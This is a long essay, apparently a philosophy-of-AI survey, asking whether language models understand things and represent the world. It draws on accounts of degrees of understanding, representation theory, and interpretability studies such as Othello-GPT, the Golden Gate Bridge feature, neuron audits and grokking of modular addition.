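| The Sun adds to the Moon's effect when the two line up with the Earth | HARBOUR | 15 | 20 |
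| The shape of the coast and sea bed raises or lowers the local tide | HARBOUR | 7 | 30 |
| Wind and air pressure change the water level on the day | HARBOUR | 3 | 20 |

If we count dependencies, HARBOUR understands the tides better than ORBIT, because it captures four and ORBIT captures two. ORBIT scores higher with the teacher's weights, 65 to 35, but HARBOUR scores higher with the harbour master's, 85 to 15. Kelp's rule doesn't rank either system above the other, because each captures something the other misses.

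Even the count depends on how someone divides the subject. If they split the row about weather into wind and air pressure, HARBOUR would gain a point without learning anything. So a claim that a language model grasps "most" of a subject means little until someone says how they divided the subject and which parts they think are important.

### Breadth, depth, accuracy and coherence

HARBOUR's grasp is broader, but ORBIT's seems deeper. On one notion of depth, which Chen and colleagues trace to the philosopher Philip Kitcher, one model is deeper than another if it includes more basic principles. Newton's laws are deeper than Kepler's because Kepler's follow from them. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) extends this series in both directions, adding Tycho Brahe before Kepler and Gauss after Newton. Brahe could list where Mars had been and estimate its position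 between observations. Kepler derived those positions from an ellipse. Newton showed that the ellipse follows from a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and Gauss related this weakening to the way a field spreads out evenly from a point in three-dimensional space.

On an ability-based account, depth of understanding depends on how well and how widely a system performs. HARBOUR could then have the deeper understanding of the two if it answered more questions about real tides correctly, even though it contains no explanation of why tides occur.

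Coherence is also distinct from accuracy. Galileo thought the Earth's own motions caused the tides by making the seas slosh about, and he rejected the idea that the Moon was responsible. His account was fairly coherent but wrong about the main cause. The person with the litmus paper has facts that are all accurate but unconnected.

Accuracy and coherence are not enough for understanding, as the invented history book showed. Kelp applies the same point to degrees of understanding, using the example of a sect founder who makes up a biological theory and, by coincidence, arrives at exactly the beliefs that a careful biologist has reached through research. Kvanvig, who measures understanding by how coherent and informative a person's beliefs are, must rank the two equally, while Kelp ranks the biologist higher.

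### The argument from gaps

Critics of language models often point to a question that a model got wrong and conclude that it never understood the subject. They assume that a system understands a subject only if its grasp has no serious gaps. Because they also hold that language models have serious gaps in nearly every subject, they conclude that the models understand almost nothing. Their argument depends on which gaps count as serious, since people would also fail a standard that required a nearly complete grasp.

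Keil's finding about helicopters comes from experiments that he and Leonid Rozenblit published in 2002. In the first, 16 Yale graduate students rated how well they understood 48 things, including zips and cylinder locks, on a scale from 1 to 7. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of these things work and rated their understanding again. Next they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forward, and rated themselves once more. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain, and fell further after the question. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. In later experiments, ratings fell much less for facts such as the names of capital cities, and hardly at all for the plots of films.

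These ratings measure what people believe about their understanding, so they are only indirect evidence of the understanding itself. But the students lowered their ratings because they had found gaps in their explanations of things they used every day. Few of us would conclude that they didn't understand zips at all. They knew what a zip is for, how to use one and roughly why it holds, which is enough for most contexts.

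The philosopher Hilary Putnam described a larger gap in 1975. He could not tell an elm from a beech, yet when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, because he could rely on other English speakers who knew the difference. He called this the division of linguistic labour. Most people would say that Putnam understood the word "elm" well enough for conversation, though they would expect more of a forester. Whether a language model can rely on human experts in the same way depends partly on its causal history, but being unable to pick out an elm would not by itself distinguish it from Putnam.

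So the argument from gaps needs a standard that people can meet. A critic can set a modest threshold and show that a particular model falls below it in one subject, but that does not support a conclusion about language models in general.

### Gaps in strange places

A critic might say that the number of gaps matters less than where they are. You would be astonished if someone who could solve problems in algebraic geometry spent a week failing to connect a working headset to a working phone. Language models have often succeeded at hard tasks while failing at much easier ones, and their benchmark results are similarly uneven.

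This pattern makes tests harder to interpret. An examiner who sees a student solve a hard problem can usually skip the easy ones, because few people can solve the hard one without being able to solve the others. An examiner can't safely do the same with a model. But this only limits what we can infer from one success. A surprising failure at one task does not show that the model succeeded at another without understanding, and our own gaps would look just as strange to a creature with the opposite pattern.

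The pattern bears on understanding itself when the connections between facts are missing. Kelp's person with the litmus paper has the facts but lacks these connections. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) similarly holds that a person understands a domain when they have integrated their knowledge of it into a structure that lets them handle new cases. On views like these, a system could know more than any human and still understand less.

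Wentworth (2025), in *Insofar As I Think LLMs "Don't Really Understand Things", What Do I Mean By That?*, suggests that language models can connect a few pieces of knowledge but don't assemble them into a consistent whole. Wentworth compares the pieces to a bag of photographs, each showing a small part of a world map that has been lost. A person would try to reassemble the map. On Wentworth's account, a model can chain three or four photographs together to answer a question, but it would never look at the whole and wonder whether the continents had once been joined, or notice that the pieces could not all belong to one map. As evidence, Wentworth describes proofs in which a model defined a symbol one way and later used it in an incompatible way.

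Wentworth offers this as a sceptic's mental picture and reports no experiment. People who replied to the post pointed out that human beliefs are patchy too. One had played a strategy game for dozens of hours before noticing that two of their rules of thumb contradicted each other. Another said that millions of people must have looked at accurate maps without thinking of continental drift. Wentworth concedes that larger models assemble larger consistent pieces, but responds, without much confidence, that people can notice and repair an inconsistency without needing a bigger brain.

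These replies weaken the contrast with people, but a system that cannot connect its pieces of information would still lack something that Kelp and many others require for understanding. Whether models can connect them is an empirical question. One reply proposed testing this by mixing up the sentences of two proofs that use the same variable names and asking a model to rebuild both. A later section describes an experiment on a network trained on Manhattan taxi routes. The network's implied street map contained impossible streets.

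### Freeborn's four conditions

Freeborn tries to allow for both impressive successes and strange failures by defining what he calls systematic understanding. The definition concerns a system, a target and one property of that target, so a system can understand when high tide comes without understanding how high it will be. The definition has four conditions, none of which mentions consciousness or belief.

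The system must contain an adequate model of some aspect of the target. "Adequate" means good enough for the purpose, so the model may simplify or even distort the target, as long as its predictions are accurate enough and come from features of the target that it does capture. For example, EQUATION's formula is adequate for a heavy ball falling a short distance.

The model must track the property without memorising it. Freeborn suggests checking this by changing things that should make no difference. A system that predicts tides should give the same answer when someone writes the date in another format. Another check is whether the system has found a short description of the data. If L is the length of a description, H a hypothesis and D the data, the hypothesis saves space only when

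L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D).

The left side is the length of the hypothesis plus whatever it leaves unexplained, and the right side is the length of a plain list. EQUATION passes easily when the set of falls is large enough, while LOOK-UP is the plain list, so it saves no space. Saving space is not enough, though, because a network can also do it by exploiting a coincidence in its training data.

Bridge principles, as Freeborn calls them, must connect the parts of the model to parts of the target. For EQUATION, these are the conventions that the input is in seconds and the output in metres. They must be fixed in advance and operate automatically, since otherwise an observer could make any system qualify by reinterpreting its output afterwards.

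Finally, the system must be able to use the model to derive the property, at least approximately. A network does not meet this condition if researchers can decode a fact from its activity but the network never uses that fact.

### What four networks learned

Freeborn applies the definition to four small cases. In one, a network learned a mathematical function whose zeros form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Its training data gave only the function's values at 262,144 separate points, not the fact that the shape has a hole, yet the surface it learned had exactly one. This is a good example of a network capturing a global fact from local data, but it is unclear whether the network meets the last condition. A separate program extracted the surface and counted the hole, and Freeborn treats that program as part of the system in one place and as the investigator's tool in another. If it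 is only a tool, the network itself does not derive the fact that the surface has a hole.

The second case uses Brahe's observations of Mars. A baseline system fitted curves directly to the planet's position in the sky over time. It captured real regularities, including the periods when Mars seems to move backwards, but contained nothing about the shape of the orbit. Another version could only choose among elliptical orbits around the Sun. It estimated the orbit's eccentricity, which measures how far an ellipse departs from a circle, at about 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093. Freeborn acknowledges that the designers had built much of Kepler's insight into this version.

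In the third case, a network learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 110 + 5 = 115, which leaves 2. Freeborn trained it on 60 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered nearly all of those correctly but did badly on the rest for a long time, as it would if it had only memorised answers. Then its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly perfect. By then, its scores had the regular structure one would expect if they depended on the sum of the two numbers. Training had penalised large weights, which favours simpler solutions. Without such a penalty, a network of this kind may go on memorising.

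The last case is a network that other researchers trained on moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal record of the board and used it to predict legal moves, as the next section describes.

### Real but fractured

Freeborn draws on these cases and other research to propose the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, which is that networks often achieve real systematic understanding, but it tends to be fragmented in five ways.

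- A network's internal quantities may not match the natural variables of the subject, as when the baseline system for Mars had curves but no orbit.
- It may cover a subject with many local rules instead of a few general ones.
- A small change in the input can move it from one local rule to another, so that its behaviour changes abruptly although nothing important about the target has changed.
- It may rely on a cue that goes with the right answer only in its training data.
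- It may mix the factors behind a phenomenon together, so that it cannot easily reuse one of them elsewhere.

Freeborn's explanation is that a flexible network can fit its data in many ways, and training usually finds a patchwork before a general rule. Once the patchwork makes few errors, little in training pushes the network to reorganise. In the addition case, the penalty on large weights provided that push.

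The four cases are better evidence that networks can understand, in Freeborn's sense, than that their understanding is usually fractured. In two of them the network eventually finds a unified structure, and in a third it does so with help. The argument for fracture relies more on other people's work, such as a 2025 study by Nikankin and colleagues, who found that the language models they examined did arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb rather than by memorising the answers or following a general method.

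Freeborn thinks that much human understanding is piecemeal too, so fracture would not make networks unlike us. A physicist can catch a ball without using Newton's equations, but would probably miss it on the Moon. The physicist also has the equations, though, which other people can inspect, criticise and apply to the Moon.

Freeborn does not extend the verdict to language models in general, because they raise two questions that people often treat as one. The first is whether a model understands language systematically. The second is whether that gives it any understanding of the world the language describes, which would require internal states that track things outside the text.

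## When does a language model represent something in the world?

A network that predicts text well is bound to contain states that track things outside the text. Beckmann and Queloz explain that a network has to break the task into intermediate quantities to predict sequences that come from a complicated process, and that in an efficient network those quantities correlate with the variables of the process. For example, what people write about San Francisco depends partly on which bridge they have in mind, so a network that predicts their writing will have some pattern of activity that rises when they mean the Golden Gate Bridge. We can expect this without looking inside the network.

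If correlation were enough for representation, every good language model would represent the world by definition. Machine-learning researchers often use "representation" that loosely, for anything between a network's input and output that affects the result. The philosopher William Ramsey, whom Yetman (2025) quotes in *Representation in large language models*, complains that this usage leaves only a "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind".

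Correlation has an exact measure, called mutual information:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

Here H(X) is the average uncertainty about X, and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains when Y is known. Suppose half the sentences in a set have singular subjects and half have plural ones, so each subject's grammatical number has one bit of uncertainty. If a state inside the model matches the number 90% of the time for both singulars and plurals, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the state carries about 0.53 bits of information about number. But carrying information is not enough for representation, because nearly everything carries a little information about nearly everything else. The measure is also symmetric, so fire carries as much information about smoke as smoke does about fire, yet fire does not represent smoke.

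### Use

A printed map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about which ink the printer had in stock. According to Yetman, the map represents only the streets because a driver uses the information about them to navigate and does nothing that depends on the information about the ink. Using the map to mop up spilled milk would not make it represent the streets, because their layout doesn't affect how well the paper soaks up milk.

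Yetman turns this into four conditions that are together sufficient for representation, without claiming that they are necessary. A system's internal state represents some feature if:

- the state carries information about the feature;
- the system can exploit that information;
- exploiting it enables behaviour related to the feature that holds up when circumstances change a little;
- the state plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

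Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, separates two questions about how a system uses an internal state. The first is whether later processing is sensitive to the state at all. Neurons differ slightly in colour, and their shades might match some pattern in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to the shades. The second is whether the state's match with the world helps to explain the system's success. Patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain used those patterns, their match with the asteroids would not help to explain how the frog catches food.

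### Function and error

The frog is also the standard example of the problem of explaining how a representation can be wrong. Flies set off a certain state in its brain, but bees sometimes do too. If the state stood for whatever sets it off, it would stand for "fly or bee" and could never be wrong. Philosophers in the tradition of Ruth Millikan answer that a state represents what it has the function of tracking, and gets this function from a history of selection. Frogs have the state today because it helped their ancestors catch flies, so a frog that snaps at a bee has made a mistake.

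Training is also a kind of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that training keeps the weights that reduce error, much as evolution keeps traits that help an animal survive. They argue that it doesn't matter that training adjustments, unlike mutations, aren't random. They seem to be right, because a state gets its function from the past success that explains why the system still has it.

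Yetman leaves the possibility of error out of the four conditions. A map that shows Toronto's highways correctly and gets everything else wrong still works for a driver who stays on the highways, so a representation can contain errors without causing failures. But the map in this example can be wrong about the side streets, so the example is no reason to think that a state that could never be wrong would represent anything.

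### Preserving structure

Researchers often say that language models contain world models. For this to be true, a model must have representations of things in the world, and those representations must also preserve the structure of what they represent. That is, when things are related in a certain way, the internal states that represent them must be related in a matching way.

Suppose that a quantity inside a model is 0.1 when a prompt mentions the French Revolution, 0.4 for the First World War and 0.7 for the first Moon landing. These values preserve the order of the events, because a higher value goes with a later date. They do not preserve the time between them, since the values are evenly spaced but the gaps between the events are 125 and 55 years. The internal relation, "higher than", can differ from the external relation it corresponds to, "later than".

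If we choose the pairing after seeing the numbers, we can get this result from any three different numbers by matching the lowest with the earliest event, and so on. So something else has to determine the pairing, such as which value occurs when a prompt mentions each event. Three values would then fall in the right order by chance one time in six, and ten values about once in 3.6 million.

Gurnee and Tegmark found a real ordering of this kind in Llama 2, a language model trained on text, along with a similar arrangement for places. But a structure inside a model is a world model only if the model uses it. The same applies to animals. Rats have "place cells", each most active in a particular location, and the cells for neighbouring locations are strongly connected. Williams treats these cells as a candidate map because, in several theories of how rats plan routes, the rat's brain uses the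 connections to find a short way to its goal.

### How to read a state and how to change it

Researchers test for information by probing. Take the question of whether a model represents the grammatical number of a subject, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". Researchers collect many sentences whose subjects they know to be singular or plural. They run the model on each sentence and record the activity in one layer as a list of numbers, **a**. They then train a small classifier, called a probe, on some of these lists. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and answers "plural" if the total

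**w** · **a** + b

is above zero. Finally, they try the probe on sentences that played no part in its training. If it does well, the layer carries information about number.

A probe that is too powerful may work out the information itself instead of finding it in the model. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt. You may be stuck on clues that a brilliant friend can follow, but if a child can follow them, you probably can too. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes. But a simple probe's failure is only weak evidence that the information is missing, because the model may be able to use information that the probe can't find.

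A successful probe may also have detected something other than what its designers intended. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones using the activity of LLaMA, a predecessor of Llama 2. The probes were right 72 to 97 percent of the time on the kinds of statement in their training data. When the researchers negated the statements, accuracy fell sharply, and some probes did worse than chance. The probes had apparently detected something that correlated with truth in the original statements.

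To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers intervene. The probe's weights pick out a direction in the space of possible activity, so researchers can replace **a** with

**a** − c**w**,

which lowers the probe's total by c|**w**|². They choose c so that a "plural" total becomes a "singular" one, and let the model carry on from there. If it now writes "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", the change in that state has changed the verb. They should also check that probes for other features still give their old answers, since otherwise the edit may have disturbed something else.

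Millière and Buckner describe how to use the same method to test for misrepresentation. Suppose a model wrongly writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If the probe detects "plural" in the model's activity, and correcting that activity also corrects the verb, that is good evidence that the model misrepresented the subject as plural.

An edit that doesn't change the model's output is harder to interpret, because networks often have backups. If either of two states is enough to produce an output, editing only one won't change it, so researchers may need to edit several states before they see an effect.

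### The Othello model

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line, and those discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of the discs on the board, which keep changing.

Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small network of the same type as a language model on millions of Othello games. Each game was a list of moves, such as F5, D6, C3, and the network received no rules and no picture of the board. Its predicted moves were legal 99.99 percent of the time. To check whether it had memorised games, they trained it again without a quarter of the possible lines of play and tested it on games that included those lines. It still chose legal moves 99.98 percent of the time, which it could not have done from memorised games alone.

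They then trained probes to classify each square of the board as black, white or empty from the network's activity, and the probes were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the worry that such a probe might recover the list of moves from the activity and compute the board using rules of Othello learned in its own training. The interventions answer this worry. When the researchers edited the activity so that a probe would read a different board, the network's predictions changed to moves that fitted the edited board, even when no legal game could produce that board.

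Li's group had needed fairly complex probes to tell black discs from white. Nanda and colleagues later found that the simplest kind of probe was enough to tell whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. They could also change the model's representation of a disc on a chosen square from "yours" to "mine" by adding a single vector, and the predicted moves changed accordingly.

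The network represents the board and uses that representation, but other results qualify the claim that it has a world model. One study found that it computes its moves from the board by combining a very large number of narrow and sometimes conflicting rules, not a few general ones. Nanda's group found that late in a game it often selects a move before it has finished computing the board, probably because by then almost every empty square is legal. There is also no evidence that it plays out future moves to choose between them.

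### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The Othello researchers knew what they were looking for. In a model trained on text about everything, nobody can list all the things to probe for. Templeton and colleagues (2024), at the AI company Anthropic, looked for features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, without deciding in advance what the features would be. They trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list of activations as a sum:

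**a** ≈ f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + f₃**d**₃ + …

Each **d** is a direction and each f is its strength. Training pushes most strengths to zero for any given text. The researchers examined which texts and images gave each direction a high strength. Among millions of features, they found one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

They tested the feature in three ways. It was sensitive to the bridge, responding to descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", to mentions in many languages and to photographs. It was also specific to the Golden Gate Bridge. Other bridges and other San Francisco landmarks activated it weakly, but it reached its highest strengths only when the Golden Gate Bridge was present. Finally, the researchers fixed its strength at ten times its normal maximum and talked to the model. Claude would ordinarily say that it has no physical form, but with the feature turned up, it answered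 "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" when asked about its form and described its orange colour and sweeping cables.

Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that the model actively exploits the feature. It shows that the feature can drive what the model writes, but ten times the maximum is far outside normal operation. Claiming to be a bridge is also not a success that needs explaining. By Williams's standard, the model's correct answers about the bridge should depend on the feature. A more direct test would be to turn the feature down and ask the model to name the orange bridge in San Francisco.

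In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how a later model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, turned particular inputs into answers, which comes closer to showing what features do in ordinary use. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the same core features responded to the same concepts in English, French and Chinese. They also report that when the model wrote poetry, features for a rhyming word became active before it wrote the line leading up to that word. However, Yetman cites evidence that probes detect representations more reliably than sparse autoencoders do.

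### What single neurons respond to

Researchers began using sparse autoencoders because individual neurons were hard to interpret. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap.

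Work from 2026 has made this view much less secure. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers can trace how a model does a task using about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. Nick Cammarata's October essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went further. Its audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, treats a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate "poles". Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90 percent of these poles have one main job. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In November, Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* separately found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

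Many reports compare the 90 percent with the roughly 2 percent of neurons that Cammarata's earlier project at OpenAI could interpret in 2023. The blogger thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* that these figures are not directly comparable. The older one comes from a different model, GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer comparison. The 2023 project interpreted 1.7 percent of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, and Cammarata now thinks that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. That is still a large change, but Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the later Othello work, objects that the essay's idea of a single meaning is too loose and that several of its examples still look mixed. Nanda also doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete account of what a neuron does, since it may do something different in combination with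 others.

A model can represent something as a direction across many neurons, without having a single neuron for it. The new findings therefore matter less for whether a model represents something than for how much researchers have to construct to find the representation. Neurons are already part of the model, while a sparse autoencoder's features depend on how researchers trained the autoencoder.

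### Whose categories are these?

A sceptic can reply that the categories come from the researchers, since someone who looks at enough pictures may find a theme in almost any of them. The most famous neuron in Cammarata's essay, from the 2014 image-recognition network Inception v1, responds to cats and to cars. In 2020 Cammarata and colleagues presented it as a textbook case of a neuron that mixes unrelated concepts. The neuron has not changed, but Cammarata now says that the cats and cars share a V shape and, according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, spotted this in about five seconds after thousands of hours spent studying the network.

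Relying on labels alone has a more serious problem. Beckmann and Queloz cite a 2025 paper by Heap and colleagues titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models, and one with random weights has not learned anything.

A good label has to predict something beyond the examples that suggested it. If the neuron responds to V shapes, it should also respond to the corner of a pool table or the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes should suppress it. Cammarata reports all three results, any of which could have turned out otherwise. In the Othello research, the simplest probes could not find the obvious categories for the discs, black and white, in the network. They succeeded only when Nanda's group switched to "mine" and "yours". If researchers could read any category they liked into the network's activity,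 black and white should have worked just as well.

Interventions are a stricter test of a label. A network with random weights may have features that someone can label, but it doesn't produce sensible sentences about bridges that an edit could change. When researchers edit a model's representation of one square on a game board, and the model then predicts exactly the moves that are legal on the edited board, it is hard to attribute the result to the researchers' imagination. This evidence supports only the labels that pass such tests, and many thousands of others rest only on a list of texts that activate the feature.

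### Poland or the word "Poland"?

Interventions cannot distinguish between two labels that predict the same results, so it can be hard to tell whether a language model represents things in the world or patterns in text. Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that models trained on text arrange colour words in somewhat the same way that people arrange the colours themselves, with similar colours close together. Williams points out that the words for similar colours also occur in similar sentences. A model might succeed by using the match between its states and these patterns of words, and the match to the colours might be a side effect.

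The same doubt applies to an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. They asked language models for capital cities and found that, at certain layers, the models got from "Poland" to "Warsaw" by adding a particular vector. When the researchers added this vector while a model was processing other countries, "China" led to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu", though in 37 percent of cases the vector had no effect. So the model uses a relation among its own states that corresponds to the relation between countries and capitals, but also to a relation between words, because people write "Warsaw" after "the capital of Poland is".

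Williams separates the task of predicting text from the task of stating facts by imagining that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and that for a while hardly anyone hears about it. A model trained earlier still answers "Warsaw", which succeeds if its task is to predict what people write but fails if its task is to name the capital. On Millikan's approach, the model's history determines its task. Pretraining rewards the likely next word whether or not it is true, so Williams concludes that pretraining alone points to the task of predicting text. In posttraining, people who rank a model's answers are often asked to prefer accurate ones. Mollo and Millière argue that this selects internal states for their contribution to true answers and so gives those states the function of tracking the world. On their view, a model can represent Poland without a camera or a body, and having either would not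 be enough.

Raters reward the answers they believe, but their beliefs about capitals depend on what the capitals are, and they can look things up. A rater who has not heard about Kraków might still train the model to say "Warsaw", but a frog's ancestors also caught flies by means of an imperfect signal. The bigger gap in the argument is that pretraining builds most of a model's internal states before anyone ranks an answer. To show that a particular state has the function of tracking Poland's capital, someone would have to show that posttraining kept or changed that state because it helped the model give true answers.

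Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that even pretraining could produce representations of the world, because tracking the world is a good way to predict what people write about it. This is plausible where writing follows the facts closely. Where it departs from them, as in the Kraków story, pretraining rewards a model for predicting the writing. The Othello model can't show what happens in such cases, because its training games contained only legal moves and so never departed from the rules.

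## Is having a representation enough for understanding?

The Othello network represents the board and uses that representation to choose its moves. Some philosophers think this kind of achievement, if rich enough, amounts to understanding. Others think a system could track every state of its subject and still not understand it. They disagree partly about what a system must represent and partly about how it must use the representation.

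### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz make the fullest case that having the right representations is enough for understanding. They take understanding to mean grasping connections, so they look for states inside networks that connect things, and they sort what they find into three tiers.

The lowest tier is conceptual understanding. A model has it when a single feature represents the same thing under many descriptions. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, responds to photographs of the bridge and to phrases about it in several languages. Such a feature is also linked to the features that help define it, so a feature for cats may activate features for mammals and fur.

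State-of-the-world understanding adds links that depend on how the world happens to be. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge could have opened in a year other than 1937, so a model has to learn the connection between the two. It can store this link in its weights, so that activity in the direction for the bridge produces activity in the direction for 1937. Facts can also change, as the state of an Othello board does during a game. Researchers trained one network on random Othello games and another on championship games. The first network's choice of move depended only on the squares that made the move legal, while the second's also depended on distant squares. Beckmann and Queloz see this as evidence that the second network treats the board as a connected system, though it may also have learned experts' habits without their reasons.

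A model has principled understanding, the highest tier, when it replaces a store of separate facts with a procedure that generates them. Beckmann and Queloz think all three tiers count as understanding because each connects things that a list of memorised answers would leave separate. They don't count memorised text or shallow shortcuts as understanding, though they agree that language models also use these.

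### Adding on a circle

Their best example of a principle is a task that Freeborn also used, which is to add two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on 30 percent of the possible pairs of numbers. The training data included examples such as 55 + 71 = 13 but did not state the rule. Like Freeborn's network, the transformer memorised the training pairs first, and it got nearly all the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

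Nanda's group then worked out from the weights what the network was doing. It represents numbers as positions on a circle, like a clock with 113 hours. Each step is 360/113 degrees, or about 3.19. Adding 55 and 71 means turning 175.2 degrees and then another 226.2, for a total of 401.4. That is one full turn plus 41.4 degrees, which is the position of 13. Every 113 steps lead back to the start, so the final position is the remainder after dividing by 113.

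The network does this with coordinates, using identities that many people learn at school, such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

It then scores each possible answer c by

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where k is the number of full turns that 113 steps make. The right answer always scores 1. If k is 1, however, the wrong answer 12 scores 0.998, which is too close for comfort. The network therefore uses five circles at once, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 13 scores 5 and 12 scores about −2.

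When the researchers removed these five frequencies from the network's output, the network did no better than chance. Removing all the other frequencies slightly improved its performance. So the network uses the circles, and they are not just a pattern an observer reads into it.

They also found that the method formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on unseen pairs was still poor. Accuracy jumped only afterwards, when the penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. The network therefore had the beginnings of a general method for thousands of passes before its test scores showed it.

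### What the fall in complexity shows

In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) measured how the complexity of such networks changes during training. They simplified a network's weights as far as they could without changing its error by more than a fixed amount, and then compressed the result. The size of the compressed file gives an upper limit on the network's complexity. Complexity rose while the networks memorised and fell as they began to generalise. Networks trained without any pressure towards simplicity stayed complex and never generalised.

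A table like LOOK-UP saves no space, so the fall in complexity shows that a network has stopped storing answers one by one and is using some pattern in them. That pattern could still be a coincidence in the training data, so the case that the network has learned a principle depends on both the compression and the circles that Nanda's group found.

The amount of training data seems to matter more than the size of the network. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, compared 384 configurations and found that doubling the training data made networks generalise about four times sooner, while doubling their width did so only about 1.2 times sooner. That fits the idea that a rule becomes useful once there are many answers to store. But the rule can take different forms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025)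 reviews work in which different network designs and training settings produced different circuits for the same sums.

Beckmann and Queloz argue that the addition circuit meets the main conditions that philosophers have set for explanatory understanding. It relies on true geometric facts, brings thousands of sums under one principle, compresses them, and handles new cases. The argument is convincing for the compression account but much less so for Hills's cognitive control, because the network takes in two numbers and returns a third, and it can neither follow an explanation nor give one. It also can't do sums on a 12-hour clock, because its modulus is fixed, just as gravity is fixed in EQUATION.

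Beckmann and Queloz partly allow for this by distinguishing "crystallized" understanding, which training has fixed in the weights, from "fluid" understanding, which would let a model find a new principle for a new kind of problem. They attribute only crystallized understanding to the addition network.

### The representation that a speaker intended

Moore (2022), in *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, also holds that representation is sufficient, but sets a different standard. Moore compares three views of what it means to understand human language. On the mapping view, understanding links words to meanings, and people who hold this view often think that only humans have access to those meanings. On the reliability view, a system understands if it responds as other speakers would expect, so a large enough table of replies would qualify. Moore prefers the view that you understand an utterance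 when it produces in you a representation similar enough to the one the speaker intended.

Someone who blurts out the right answer without thinking has not understood the question, so Moore concludes that reliable answers are necessary for understanding but may not be enough. This rarely matters in ordinary conversation. If Alisha texts "I'm unhappy" and Bowen replies "Why aren't you happy?", she doesn't need to look inside his head, because she can assume that his mind works much like hers. She can't assume this about a chatbot, so Moore wants researchers to examine what models represent. The argument requires a model's representations to be similar to a person's. A thermostat represents the temperature, but not in much the same way a person does.

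Moore thought in 2022 that, by this standard, it was generally a mistake to say that language models understand. The standard suits conversation, where the aim is to convey what someone has in mind, better than it suits arithmetic. The addition network adds by turning five circles at once, which few people do, so the standard would count this difference against the network even though it has no effect on its sums.

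### Dominoes, proofs and atoms

In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue that having a world model does not amount to human-level understanding. They use "world model" to mean an internal representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. They don't deny that AI systems could understand things in some other way. Their argument uses three cases.

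Douglas Hofstadter imagined a computer made of dominoes that spring back up after they fall. To find out whether 641 is prime, you line up 641 dominoes in an input stretch and tip the first one. The falling dominoes set off chains that test for divisors. If a chain finds one, the dominoes in a "divisor stretch" fall, and if none does, those in a "prime stretch" fall. Since 641 is prime, the divisor stretch stays standing. A model that tracks every domino can explain this only by tracing how each domino stayed up because the ones next to it did. That explanation is true, but it leaves out the reason the whole stretch stayed standing, which is that 641 is prime.

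Such a model would still predict very well. If you used 642 dominoes instead, it could simulate each fall and correctly predict that the divisor stretch would go down. It could answer a great many of Woodward's "what if things had been different?" questions without representing primality. To reveal this gap, you would have to ask about something other than dominoes, such as what would happen if someone built the same computer out of water pipes. Anyone who knew that the machine tests for primes could answer at once, but the domino model would have no basis for an answer.

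The second case is mathematical proof. The mathematician Henri Poincaré observed that most people who check every step of a proof still want to know why the steps come in that order. Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes by supposing that a finite list contains them all, multiplying them together and adding one. No prime on the list divides the result, so the list must have left one out. A model that tracks the logical state after each step can confirm that every step follows from the earlier ones, but tracking the state doesn't explain why anyone would think of adding one.

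Gupta and Pruthi's more extreme example is Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that every prime which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares. For the prime 13, the proof considers the positive whole numbers that satisfy

x² + 4yz = 13.

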